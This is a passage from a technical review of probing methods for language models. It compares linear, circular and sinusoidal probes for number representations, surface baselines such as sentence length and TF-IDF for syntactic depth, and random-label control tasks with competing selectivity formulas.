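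Zhu and colleagues considered whether the precision was low because the models encode numbers non-linearly or because they encode them imprecisely. They trained a small neural network with 256 hidden units as a probe, found no clear improvement in MSE, and therefore concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. But I don't think this comparison can settle the question, because both probes minimized squared error on the log scale.

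In 5,678, an error of 1 in the thousands digit adds about 850,000 times as much squared error on that scale as an error of 1 in the units digit. Training would therefore do little to make either probe use the units digit, even if the hidden states contained it exactly.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the mistakes of Llama 3 8B. They gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the correct answer was 833, for example, the model was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. If it stored a value as a point on a line and the point moved slightly, 834 should be a typical mistake. The model also had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It was wrong in 6% of cases when they differed in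 the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds, so a larger difference did not make the task reliably easier.

This suggested that the model represents each digit separately. To test the idea, Levy and Geva used circular probes, which treat the ten digits like the hours on a clock face. A digit t has the coordinates

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

so neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. The probe computes two weighted sums of the hidden state, one for each coordinate, and converts the resulting point to an angle and then to a digit. Each decimal place has its own probe. Training minimizes squared error, as in an ordinary regression, but the target is a point on the circle.

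The probes used the numbers up to 2,000, with 1,800 for training and 200 for validation. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. Average accuracy from layer 3 onwards was 91% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. At the best layer, it was 96% for Llama and 100% for Mistral.

The same method failed with whole numbers placed on a single circle of 2,000 positions, where average accuracy was at most 1%. Neighbouring positions are 0.18 degrees apart, so the probe would have needed 200 times the precision.

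Levy and Geva also repeated the experiment with numbers written in other bases. In base 9, numbers up to 2,000 have at most four digits, as they do in base 10, but average accuracy was 7% for Llama and 8% for Mistral. A probe flexible enough to learn any set of digit labels should have done equally well in both bases.

### Why a line followed by rounding fails on a circle

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared several probes on the same hidden states. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with additions such as 327 + 471 and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model's answer. The probes were trained to predict the hundreds digit of that answer. The 800 sums were balanced over the digits 2 to 9, with 70% used for training and 30% for testing.

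A ridge regression with rounded output had low accuracy at all 26 layers. Three other probes reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers: a circular probe, a logistic regression with one set of weights per digit, and a neural network with 512 hidden units. On Microsoft's Phi-3, the same three kinds exceeded 90%.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the hidden state places each digit exactly at its position on the circle, without any noise. A linear regression has to combine the two coordinates into a single weighted sum. This amounts to choosing a direction across the circle and measuring how far each point lies along it. As one moves around the circle, that distance rises on one half and falls on the other, while the digits rise all the way from 0 to 9 and then drop back to 0. No direction can match this pattern. If all ten digits are equally common, the least-squares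 solution is

ŷ = 4.5 − cos(36°t) − 3.08 sin(36°t).

The right half of the table repeats the fit for the digits 2 to 9 only, as in the data of Sun and colleagues.

| True digit | Fit on 0–9 | Rounded | Fit on 2–9 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 4 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.88 | 2 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 2 | 2.71 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 5.50 | 6 | 4.64 | 5 |
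| 6 | 7.12 | 7 | 6.36 | 6 |
| 7 | 7.74 | 8 | 7.75 | 8 |
| 8 | 7.12 | 7 | 8.29 | 8 |
| 9 | 5.50 | 6 | 7.75 | 8 |

With all ten digits, only the 4 is predicted correctly, and only because its prediction of 3.5 rounds up. Accuracy is 10%, the same as always guessing one digit would give. Yet R² is 0.63 and the correlation is 0.80, because low digits still tend to get low predictions. The formula for normally distributed errors would give an accuracy of 23%.

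A circular probe and logistic regression would both get all ten digits right. Logistic regression is also linear, but it can give each digit its own weights, which point towards that digit's position on the circle, so the correct digit always scores highest. The hidden state thus contains the digit in a form that ten weighted sums can recover but a single weighted sum cannot.

The circle may not fully explain the failure in Gemma. Without 0 and 1, the circle has a gap, and the linear fit improves to an R² of 0.89 and an accuracy of 50%. Sun and colleagues describe their linear probe's accuracy as low at every layer, so something else probably contributed. Overfitting is plausible, since they fitted 2,304 weights to 560 training examples with only a light penalty. The resulting noise can easily push a regression's output past a rounding boundary, whereas a classifier is still right as long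 as the correct digit has the highest score.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the successful probes could have done the addition themselves. At layer 5, neural network probes recovered the digits of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes at that layer predicted the hundreds digit of the sum much less accurately than probes in the last layers. Even with access to the inputs, the probes evidently could not learn addition from so few examples.

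### Probes built from waves

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) studies input embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The models tested, from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so each model has exactly one input vector for each of these numbers.

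Since the vectors differ, a lookup table could identify every number. The interesting test is whether a rule learned from some numbers works for others. The researchers divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested on each group in turn, with probes that had not seen those numbers in training. They compared four kinds of probe:

- a linear regression on the number, with the output rounded;
- a linear regression on the logarithm, converted back and rounded;
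- a classifier that describes each number by its binary digits;
- a classifier that describes each number by the values of many sine and cosine waves, known as a sinusoidal probe.

Both classifiers compress the embedding to 100 dimensions, map the descriptions of all 1,000 numbers into the same space, and choose the number whose description best matches the embedding. They can therefore predict numbers absent from training, which an ordinary classifier cannot.

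The sinusoidal probe consistently had the highest accuracy and was nearly perfect on most models. On Llama 3 1B, it failed only on 0, 4, 977 and 999, for an accuracy of 99.6%. As controls, Kadlčík and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random vectors and, separately, shuffled them among the numbers. Accuracy fell to 0 in both cases, so the probe's built-in waves could not produce the result without matching structure in the embeddings.

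The waves are like clocks running at different speeds. Suppose three clocks complete a turn every 1,000, 100 and 10 units, and a probe can read each to within 3% of a turn. For the number 377, the slowest clock narrows the value to 377 ± 30, the next to ± 3, and the fastest to ± 0.3, which is close enough to round correctly. A linear probe has to get within half a unit on a single scale of 1,000, or 0.05% of the range. If its errors are normally distributed, rounding correctly even 68% of the time would require an R² of 0.999997.

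The comparison is somewhat unfair to the linear probes, which probably overfitted. The researchers fitted them without a ridge penalty on at most 950 training vectors per fold, although each Llama 3 1B embedding has 2,048 dimensions.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the work to hidden states. They took numbers from ordinary text, including medical and cooking texts, and tested every layer of six models on numbers not in the training data. Their new version of the probe learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave. Both sinusoidal probes exceeded 90% accuracy in most cases and outperformed the types of probe used in earlier work. Most results below 80% came from a model's first or last layer.

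### What a low rounded score can mean

The exact-match results vary widely, partly because the studies require different things of a correct answer.

| Study | Model | Probe | Correct if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | Linear, on logarithms | Within 1% | Under 50% |
| Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B | One circle per digit | All digits right | 91% (best layer 96%) |
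| Levy and Geva | Mistral 7B | One circle per digit | All digits right | 92% (best layer 100%) |
| Kadlčík and colleagues | Llama 3 1B | Sinusoidal | Number right | 99.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Circular, logistic or neural network | Hundreds digit right | About 92% |

A low rounded score may mean that the information is missing, that it is present but imprecise, or that the probe has the wrong functional form to recover it. The results for Mistral 7B are evidence against the information being missing, at least for numbers up to 2,000. They don't show whether the model keeps every digit of a ten-digit number.

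In other models, a digit structure does seem to be absent. *Convergent Evolution* (2026)

 trains circular probes on the number embeddings of small models that learned only addition. For a model trained on 9-digit addition, the probe identified the last digit with 84% accuracy. For one trained on 3-digit addition, it reached 11%, when guessing would give 10%. A circular probe could have missed a digit structure of some other shape, but *Convergent Evolution* also reports that the second model's embeddings lack the periodic patterns present in the first, a result that does not depend on training a probe.

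If the information is imprecise, the errors should cluster around the true value. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that a single linear projection of the hidden state recovers the size of a number with a relative error of about 2.3% in simple synthetic text and 19% in scientific papers. An error of 2.3% is less than half a unit for 20 but almost 9 units for 375. The projection therefore gives a rough magnitude, enough to tell 20 from 375 but not 375 from 376. Other directions in the same hidden state may still encode the exact digits.

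The third explanation is most likely when another probe succeeds on the same hidden states and fails on suitable controls. The experiment on Gemma is a clear example, and Štefánik and colleagues give another for long numbers that Llama 1B splits into several tokens. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates hidden states into token predictions, recovered earlier parts of a number with at most about 50% accuracy. A sinusoidal probe recovered the part immediately before the current one 99% of the time.

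A sinusoidal probe can have the wrong shape too. It scored poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. Yet this model made errors in only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions with numbers below 1,000. The model clearly has access to the numbers' values, so the low score reflects a mismatch between the probe and the embeddings.

The pattern of errors can also reveal a fault in the probe. Štefánik and colleagues trained their probe on the days of the week with one day left out, and did the same for the months. On every model, it got 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months right, and the errors were always Monday and January. When they reversed the lists, it failed on Sunday and December instead. They suspect that the probe cannot handle the value zero, which each list assigns to its first item. Without the reversal, the error on Monday would have looked like information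 missing from the models.

### Changing the numbers inside the model

Interventions test a probe's shape in a different way. If a model uses the structure the probe found, changing that structure should change the model's answers predictably.

Zhu and colleagues shifted the hidden states of Mistral 7B by a fixed step along their probe's direction while the model added 4-digit numbers. They used a lenient criterion, counting any larger answer as a success. When they changed layers 14 to 19, the intervention succeeded in 73% of cases, far more often than a baseline that did not use the probe's direction. For 2936 + 3519, the answer went from 6455 to 12515. When Levy and Geva adapted the method to aim for a specific number in Llama 3 8B, the model produced that number less than 1% of the time.

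Levy and Geva then used their circles to shift one digit by 5. For example, they changed the tens digit in "375 + 0 =" and checked whether the model answered 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were less than one step from the target in the digit concerned. A random number would match the intended answer 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore have some causal role, but the low rate of exact answers suggests that the model also stores the number in other ways.

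In another experiment, while Mistral 7B computed 5678 + 1234, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the final digit of 5678 with the one from the final digit of 9999. A probe can read the whole value 9999 from the substituted state, but the model answered 6913, which is 5679 + 1234, so it used only the last digit of 9999.

Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers that their sinusoidal probe got wrong in Llama 3 1B until the probe decoded them correctly. The model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. Four tokens are a very small sample, but the result suggests that the probe had detected a structure that matters for arithmetic.

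### From numerals to linguistic counts

A model has no obvious reason to store tree depth or sentence length in decimal digits, so these results don't suggest that a probe for tree depth should use circles with ten positions. But the linear probe can also fail when the points don't form a complete circle. In the calculation for the digits 2 to 9, they didn't, and the linear fit still gave 2 and 4 the same prediction. Any ordered property that lies along a sufficiently curved path could produce a respectable R² and poor rounded accuracy in the same way.

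Some researchers have started to look for such curves in counts that do not appear as numerals in the text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* examines how models track the number of characters since the last line break, which they need to predict where the next break belongs. It uses linear probes to find the layers where this count is easiest to recover, and plots the geometry of the hidden states across several model families.

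For tree depth, a researcher can check for the same problem by fitting a classifier and a regression to the same hidden states. A small advantage for the classifier after rounding may only reflect that it predicts the mode while the regression predicts the mean. A gap as large as the one in Gemma would suggest that the regression has the wrong shape or has overfitted. Refitting the regression with a stronger penalty would help separate these explanations. The classifier also needs its own control with random labels.

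## Evidence from annotated sentences and simple text baselines

Longer sentences tend to have deeper syntax trees, so a probe that detects only sentence length can predict tree depth fairly well. To measure how well, researchers use a surface baseline, a predictor that receives only easily counted features of the text, such as its length or the words in it.

### What sentence length alone predicts

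Miaschi and colleagues used such a baseline in their study of BERT. They took 23,943 English sentences from three treebanks, collections of sentences annotated with syntax trees. For each of their 68 features and each layer, they fitted a linear support vector regression, which penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. They used five-fold cross-validation, so each sentence served once as test data.

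Their baseline, which needs no training, is the Spearman correlation between sentence length and the feature's value. Because this correlation depends only on order, any model whose predicted tree depth always increases with sentence length would get the same score.

| Group of features | BERT, average over layers | Sentence length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
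| Parts of speech | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Verb inflection | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Syntactic relations | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Subordination | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Order of subject and object | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Sentence and word length | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Verbs and their dependents | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Tree structure | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| All 68 features | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

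Tree structure ties for the highest BERT score and has the smallest gap between BERT and the baseline. Counting words is enough to get most of that score, so the BERT column alone doesn't show that BERT encodes tree structure better than almost any other property.

Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of how much the probe explains beyond length. Length accounts for 0.49 of the variation in tree structure and the probe for 0.61. If the probe's predictions capture everything that length can predict, the probe explains about 23% of the variation that length leaves unexplained. The same calculation for all 68 features gives 39%.

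These averages can hide large differences. The group for sentence and word length contains just those two features. Sentence length correlates perfectly with itself, so word length must have a baseline of about 0.04 for the two to average 0.52. The tree-structure group combines parse depth with the length of dependency links, clauses and prepositional chains, so the gap for depth alone may differ from 0.08. The BERT scores are also averaged over all 12 layers, and the last few layers score lower, so the gap at the best layer is probably larger.

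### TF-IDF and Glot500-m in seven languages

Kokot and Poelman used a stronger baseline than length. They collected 8,620 questions in Arabic, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Russian, with 921 to 1,376 per language, and used an automatic parser to produce syntax trees. Their probes on Glot500-m are neural networks with three layers and 128 hidden units, trained to minimize squared error. The first layer alone has about 98,000 weights, far more than the number of questions, so overfitting is a risk.

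The baseline uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by one number for each token in the vocabulary. The number is high if the token is frequent in this text and rare in others. TF-IDF ignores word order, so it does not encode the syntax tree, but it does record words such as "that" and "of", which often come with deeper trees. Kokot and Poelman trained a ridge regression on these vectors, and also XGBoost, which sums the predictions of many small decision trees. They also fine-tuned Glot500-m itself on each task and computed the error of always predicting the mean.

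Their main results table lists these squared errors, each with the language it comes from.

| Property | TF-IDF, ridge | TF-IDF, XGBoost | Best probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.042 (Arabic) | 0.032 (Arabic) | 0.004 (Russian) | 0.006 (Russian) |
| Maximum tree depth | 0.013 (English) | 0.013 (English) | 0.002 (Korean) | 0.017 (Russian) |
| Average dependency length | 0.007 (English) | 0.007 (English) | 0.013 (Russian) | 0.002 (Finnish) |
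| Average subordinate chain length | 0.015 (English) | 0.055 (Indonesian) | 0.053 (Japanese) | 0.019 (English) |
| Average dependents per verb | 0.042 (English) | 0.066 (Finnish) | 0.070 (Japanese) | 0.030 (Arabic) |
| Share of content words | 0.033 (Indonesian) | 0.082 (Korean) | 0.036 (Indonesian) | 0.023 (English) |
| Combined score | 0.032 (Russian) | 0.017 (English) | 0.016 (Japanese) | 0.020 (English) |

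Of the six properties, only token count and tree depth are whole numbers. At face value, the probes do clearly better than TF-IDF on both and slightly better on the combined score, but they do worse on the other four properties.

However, most rows compare different languages, whose labels vary by different amounts. For dependency length, TF-IDF has a mean squared error of 0.007 in English, and the probe has 0.013 in Russian. Always predicting the mean gives 0.009 in English and 0.017 in Russian, so TF-IDF reduces that error by 22% and the probe by 24%, even though the probe's error is nearly twice that of TF-IDF.

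The 0.002 for tree depth, the most impressive number in the table, is almost certainly a misprint for 0.020, which the paper's appendix gives for the same language and layer. Kokot and Poelman also report that this probe's error is 57% lower than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. If the error were 0.002, the shuffled-label probe would have an error of about 0.005, far below the 0.037 for always predicting the mean, and a probe cannot achieve that by learning from random labels. The appendix has similar misprints. It gives 0.007 for Japanese verbs, where the main table has 0.070, and 0.090 for English dependency length, where 0.009 fits the other figures.

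With these corrections, the appendix allows a fairer comparison within each language. The next table covers tree depth and shows the better of the two TF-IDF models. The R² columns give the share of the mean baseline's error that each method removes.

| Language | Always the mean | TF-IDF | Best probe (layer) | R², TF-IDF | R², probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.052 | 0.028 | 0.028 (6) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
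| English | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.016 (8) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Finnish | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.016 (7) | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Indonesian | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.024 (1) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Japanese | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.072 (9) | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Korean | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.020 (2) | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.016 (6) | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The probe has lower error than TF-IDF in three languages, higher error in two, and ties with it in the other two. This is weak evidence that Glot500-m encodes tree depth beyond what can be inferred from its input tokens. The language counts for the other properties are similarly mixed.

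| Property | Probe has lower error | Tie | TF-IDF has lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Maximum tree depth | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average dependency length | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average subordinate chain length | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Average dependents per verb | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of content words | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The main table can be misleading. For the share of content words, TF-IDF wins only in Indonesian, but the table gives it the advantage because both figures come from that language.

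Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Kokot and Poelman also trained classifiers to tell yes/no questions from other questions. Most of the accuracies in five of the languages are multiples of 1/110, which suggests test sets of about 110 questions. If the errors are normally distributed, an MSE from a test set of that size has a standard error of about 13% of its value. The gap between 0.016 and 0.017 in Russian is well within that. The comparison also favours the probe slightly, because its figure is the best of 12 layers and TF-IDF's is the best of two models.

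In six of the seven languages, the worst layer for tree depth is the last one, where the probe does no better than always predicting the mean. The last layer may have lost the information, or the probe, a network with very little training data, may have failed to learn from it. A ridge regression on the same hidden states would help to decide between these explanations. The fine-tuned model had a higher error than the frozen model's best probe in every language except Japanese. Kokot and Poelman suggest that fine-tuning may destroy information from pre-training, but unstable training on about a thousand questions could also explain the result.

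For token count, even a perfect score would show little about how well the model handles language, since anyone can count the tokens directly. The result is still informative about the method, because averaging the hidden states over all tokens removes the most obvious trace of length. The probe's R² ranges from 0.06 in Korean to 0.67 in Russian.

### Converting the errors to links and tokens

All of these errors are measured on labels scaled from 0 to 1. According to Kokot's description of the dataset on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, under the name rokokot, the labels were scaled separately for each language. The published training labels show that the scaling also differed by question type within English. Scaled tree depths are multiples of 1/4 for English yes/no questions and multiples of 1/7 for other English questions. For example, "Is seaweed a form of algae?" and "When did the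 UK adopt the metric system?" both have a depth of 2, but their labels are 0.25 and 0.143.

Even a probe that recovered the depth perfectly would have to identify the question type to predict the label. TF-IDF can often identify the type from a single word, such as "when", which may explain part of its success.

Multiplying an MSE by the square of the range converts it to whole units. The table is based on the assumptions that the test labels have the same ranges as the training labels, that both types of question have the same normalised error, and that the errors are normally distributed. The first figure in each pair is for yes/no questions and the second for other questions.

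| Result | Normalised MSE | Range | MSE in squared units | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean tree depth, as printed | 0.002 | 8 / 10 | 0.13 / 0.20 | 84% / 74% |
| Korean tree depth, corrected | 0.020 | 8 / 10 | 1.3 / 2.0 | 34% / 28% |
| English tree depth, probe | 0.016 | 4 / 7 | 0.26 / 0.78 | 68% / 43% |
| English tree depth, TF-IDF | 0.013 | 4 / 7 | 0.21 / 0.64 | 73% / 47% |
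| Russian token count, probe | 0.004 | 18 / 41 | 1.3 / 6.7 | 34% / 15% |

The misprint matters because an MSE of 0.002 would mean the Korean probe usually predicts the exact depth, while an MSE of 0.020 would mean it is wrong about two times in three. The normalised error for Russian token count is a quarter of that for English tree depth, but the accuracy is much lower because token count has a range several times as wide.

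These accuracies are only estimates. The real ones require the individual predictions, each converted with the range for its own type of question.

### Separating depth from length

A TF-IDF comparison still needs a separate length baseline. Many implementations rescale every TF-IDF vector to the same norm, which makes the number of tokens harder to recover. A probe can then beat TF-IDF on tree depth just by detecting sentence length better.

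Ravishankar and colleagues divided sentences into bins by length and sampled the same number of trees of each depth from every bin, so the bin alone does not predict depth. They call this procedure naive, and length may still predict depth within a bin. In a bin of 17 to 20 words, for example, the 20-word sentences may have deeper trees than the shorter ones. Narrower bins reduce the problem but require more data, because short sentences with deep trees are rare.

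Balancing the test set so that every depth is equally common also lowers the constant baseline's F1 and makes the labels vary more than in ordinary text. An R² from a balanced test set is therefore not comparable with one from natural sentences.

A researcher can instead keep the natural sentences and regress length out of the labels. They subtract from each sentence's depth the average depth of training sentences of the same length. The probe then learns to predict the remainder, for example that a sentence is 1.3 links deeper than usual for its length. An R² above 0 on new sentences means the hidden states contain information about depth that length does not provide.

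The remainders are not whole numbers, so rounding them makes no sense. To compute F1, the researcher has to add the average depth for the sentence's length back to the predicted remainder and then round the sum. This score includes the contribution of length again, so the researcher has to compare it with the score of rounded predictions based on length alone.

**Reporting the gain.** The simplest option is to train one model on length and another on length together with the hidden state, and to report both. This works for any score. The gain can also be expressed as a share of what length leaves unexplained:

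(R² with both − R² with length) / (1 − R² with length).

Suppose tree depth has a standard deviation of 1.5 and errors are normal. The correlations that Miaschi and colleagues report for tree structure imply an R² of 0.49 for length and 0.61 for the probe. The scores would then be as follows.

| Predictor | R² | MSE | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | 0 | 2.25 | 26% |
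| Length only | 0.49 | 1.15 | 36% |
| Probe | 0.61 | 0.88 | 41% |

The probe is 15 percentage points more accurate than a constant prediction, but length alone accounts for 10 of them.

Controlling for length can also be too strict. Tree depth correlates with length, so the hidden states of a model that computes depth will too. All of these methods attribute whatever depth and length share to length. A gain over length is therefore good evidence that the hidden states encode something more than length, but the absence of a gain does not prove that they don't encode depth.

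Length is also only one surface feature that could explain a result. For example, a sentence with several relative pronouns is likely to have a deep tree, whatever its length. A gain over the baseline is more convincing when the baseline includes more of these features. For syllable counts, an obvious feature to include is the number of letters in the word. Liao and Shi used random syllable counts as control labels, but this control cannot show how much of their R² could be explained by spelling alone.

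Removing length from a larger set of predictors answers a different question. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, for example, reverses the usual direction of probing by using 46 features of a text to predict how many independent directions the hidden states of neighbouring texts vary in. In layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B, the R² was 0.505 with all the features and 0.476 without the four describing the number and length of sentences and tokens. In layer 2, it fell from 0.256 to 0.215.

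Length may still matter despite the small drops, because the remaining features include tree depth and the average length of dependency links, from which a model can partly reconstruct it. Testing a model with length as its only input would show how much length predicts on its own. The study's TF-IDF baseline is a better example to follow because it has 46 inputs, the same number as the full set of linguistic features. The baseline reached at most 0.274 in layer 16 and 0.154 in layer 2.

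### Merging rare depths

Very deep trees are rare, so studies that treat depth as a set of classes often have too few examples of the highest values. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia models for the depth of each word in an English treebank. Depths ranged from 0 to 16, but the researchers merged depths of 11 and above into one class, leaving 12 classes, and scored a linear classifier by accuracy. In all their classification tasks, they kept only classes with at least 100 training words and 10 test words.

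For a fixed set of predictions, merging classes can only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. For example, if a classifier predicts 12 for a word at depth 14, the answer is wrong with 17 classes but correct with 12 classes.

The effect of merging the deepest classes on F1 depends on how the per-class scores are averaged. Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.5 for each depth from 0 to 10, and words at depths 11 to 16 make up 1% of the total. The classifier predicts a depth in that range for some of these deep words, but never the correct one. Its F1 is 0 for each of those depths separately and 0.4 when they are merged into one class.

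| Score | 17 separate depths | 12 classes, with 11+ merged |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.495 | 0.499 |

Macro F1 rises by half without any change in the predictions, because merging turns six classes with a score of 0 into one class with a score of 0.4. Weighted F1 hardly changes. Merging can also lower F1, for instance when it combines a class the probe predicts well with one it predicts far too often.

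Squared error is much more sensitive than weighted F1 to the deep words. If the average depth is 4 and 1% of words have a depth of 14, those words contribute 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance of the labels. Treating "11+" as 11 reduces their contribution to about 0.5. These words can therefore change R² substantially while barely affecting weighted F1. A paper that merges classes should give the cut-off and the number of examples above it, and compute R² from the original depths.

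Dropping rare classes, unlike merging them, removes the difficult examples from the test set, so the score applies only to the remaining range. Wang and colleagues dropped five of the 35 types of grammatical relation but kept the deepest words by merging classes.

### No direct comparison so far

We found no study that reports both MSE and weighted F1 after rounding for the same linguistic counts, so we don't know how often the two scores rank layers or models differently on natural sentences.

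Kokot and Poelman have published their data and code, so a direct comparison would not require new annotation. It would require rerunning the probes, converting the predictions to links and tokens, and scoring them both ways alongside a length-only model.

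## Evidence from random labels and untrained networks

Length and TF-IDF baselines show how much of a score simple features of the text can explain, but not how much comes from the probe, which trains on thousands of labelled examples and may learn the task from them. Researchers estimate the probe's contribution by replacing the labels with random ones or the trained language model with an untrained one.

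### One random label per word

The best-known test with random labels comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word. They build the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus (each is called a word type).
2. Draw one random tag for each word type, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
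3. Give this tag to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the test data, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with the random tags, and score it on the test data.

If "bank" is randomly assigned the adverb tag in the control task, it keeps that tag in every sentence. No rule connects words to their tags, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word from the hidden state and memorising its tag. The highest accuracy it can reach is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

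Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, and the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. They also tested probes that find the head of each word. In the control task for these probes, a given word type always attaches in the same way, either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
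|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Head of the word | Bilinear (one weight matrix) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Head of the word | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the large neural network is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the control task. Its extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorising words. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it left the network's selectivity at 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

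The neural network often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name to form its own distinction between singular and plural names.

The method applies unchanged to integer-valued properties of words. To build a control for a word's depth in its syntax tree, a researcher assigns each word type one random depth, drawn from the distribution of real depths.

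### Shuffling labels across examples

Some later studies that cite Hewitt and Liang shuffle the labels across examples instead, so two occurrences of the same word usually get different labels. A large probe can still memorise the training labels, but they contain no information about the test labels, so it can do no better on the test set than predict a constant.

For properties of whole sentences, the two controls differ little in practice, because hardly any sentence occurs twice. A probe could learn a control task only if the labels were based on parts that recur. One option would be to assign each word type a random number and label each sentence with the sum of its words' numbers. The control score would then measure how easily the probe learns an arbitrary count from the words alone.

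As a control for syllable counts, Liao and Shi gave each word a random integer from 0 to 8 and trained ridge regressions to predict it from the hidden states of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. R² was zero or negative at every layer, and they conclude that their probes lack the capacity to memorise arbitrary labels.

This conclusion doesn't follow. The test words were not in the training set, so memorising the training labels could not have raised the test score, however large the probe's capacity. The control would have exposed some mistakes, such as scoring a probe on its own training words, but it cannot measure memorisation.

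### Two formulas for regression

Accuracy on real and control labels can simply be subtracted, but researchers who use regression have defined selectivity in two ways. Kokot and Poelman, who shuffle the labels three times for each task, use a ratio:

(control MSE − real MSE) / control MSE.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, also shuffle the labels but use a difference:

real R² − control R².

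To compare them, let k be the control MSE divided by the variance of the labels. The control R² is then 1 − k. The real MSE is (1 − R²) times the variance, where R² is the probe's score on the real labels. Substituting these gives

ratio = 1 − (1 − R²) / k

difference = R² + k − 1.

A well-regularised probe learns almost nothing from shuffled labels and predicts values close to their mean. Its MSE is therefore close to the label variance, so k is close to 1 and both formulas reduce to R². The control then adds nothing to the comparison with always predicting the mean. For example, Kokot and Poelman's best probe for the number of tokens in Russian has a selectivity of 0.68 and an R² of 0.67.

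When k is larger than 1, selectivity rises without any improvement in the real predictions. For average dependency length in English, both of Kokot and Poelman's TF-IDF models have an MSE of 0.007 and an R² of about 0.22. But the ridge regression has a selectivity of 0.36 and XGBoost has 0.73, which imply control errors of about 0.011 and 0.026. Unless one of the reported figures is another misprint, XGBoost overfitted the shuffled labels so badly that its control error was nearly three times the label variance. Kokot and Poelman suggest that selectivity above 0.5 indicates "genuine" linguistic patterns, a threshold that XGBoost passes and the ridge regression does not, even though the two models are equally accurate.

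Tikhomirova and Wulff's study shows how this can affect a comparison of layers. They probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and the age at which people learn them. Each ridge regression used a random set of 4,000 words, with five-fold cross-validation. With shuffled labels, R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so the difference formula raised the real R² by 0.01 to 0.58.

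In the five BERT-like models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 7% of cases according to selectivity, but in 30% according to R². The control probes probably overfitted less in those layers, which gave selectivity a smaller bonus there. Such differences between layers can come from something as trivial as the scale of the hidden states, because a fixed ridge penalty restrains a probe less when the hidden states contain larger numbers.

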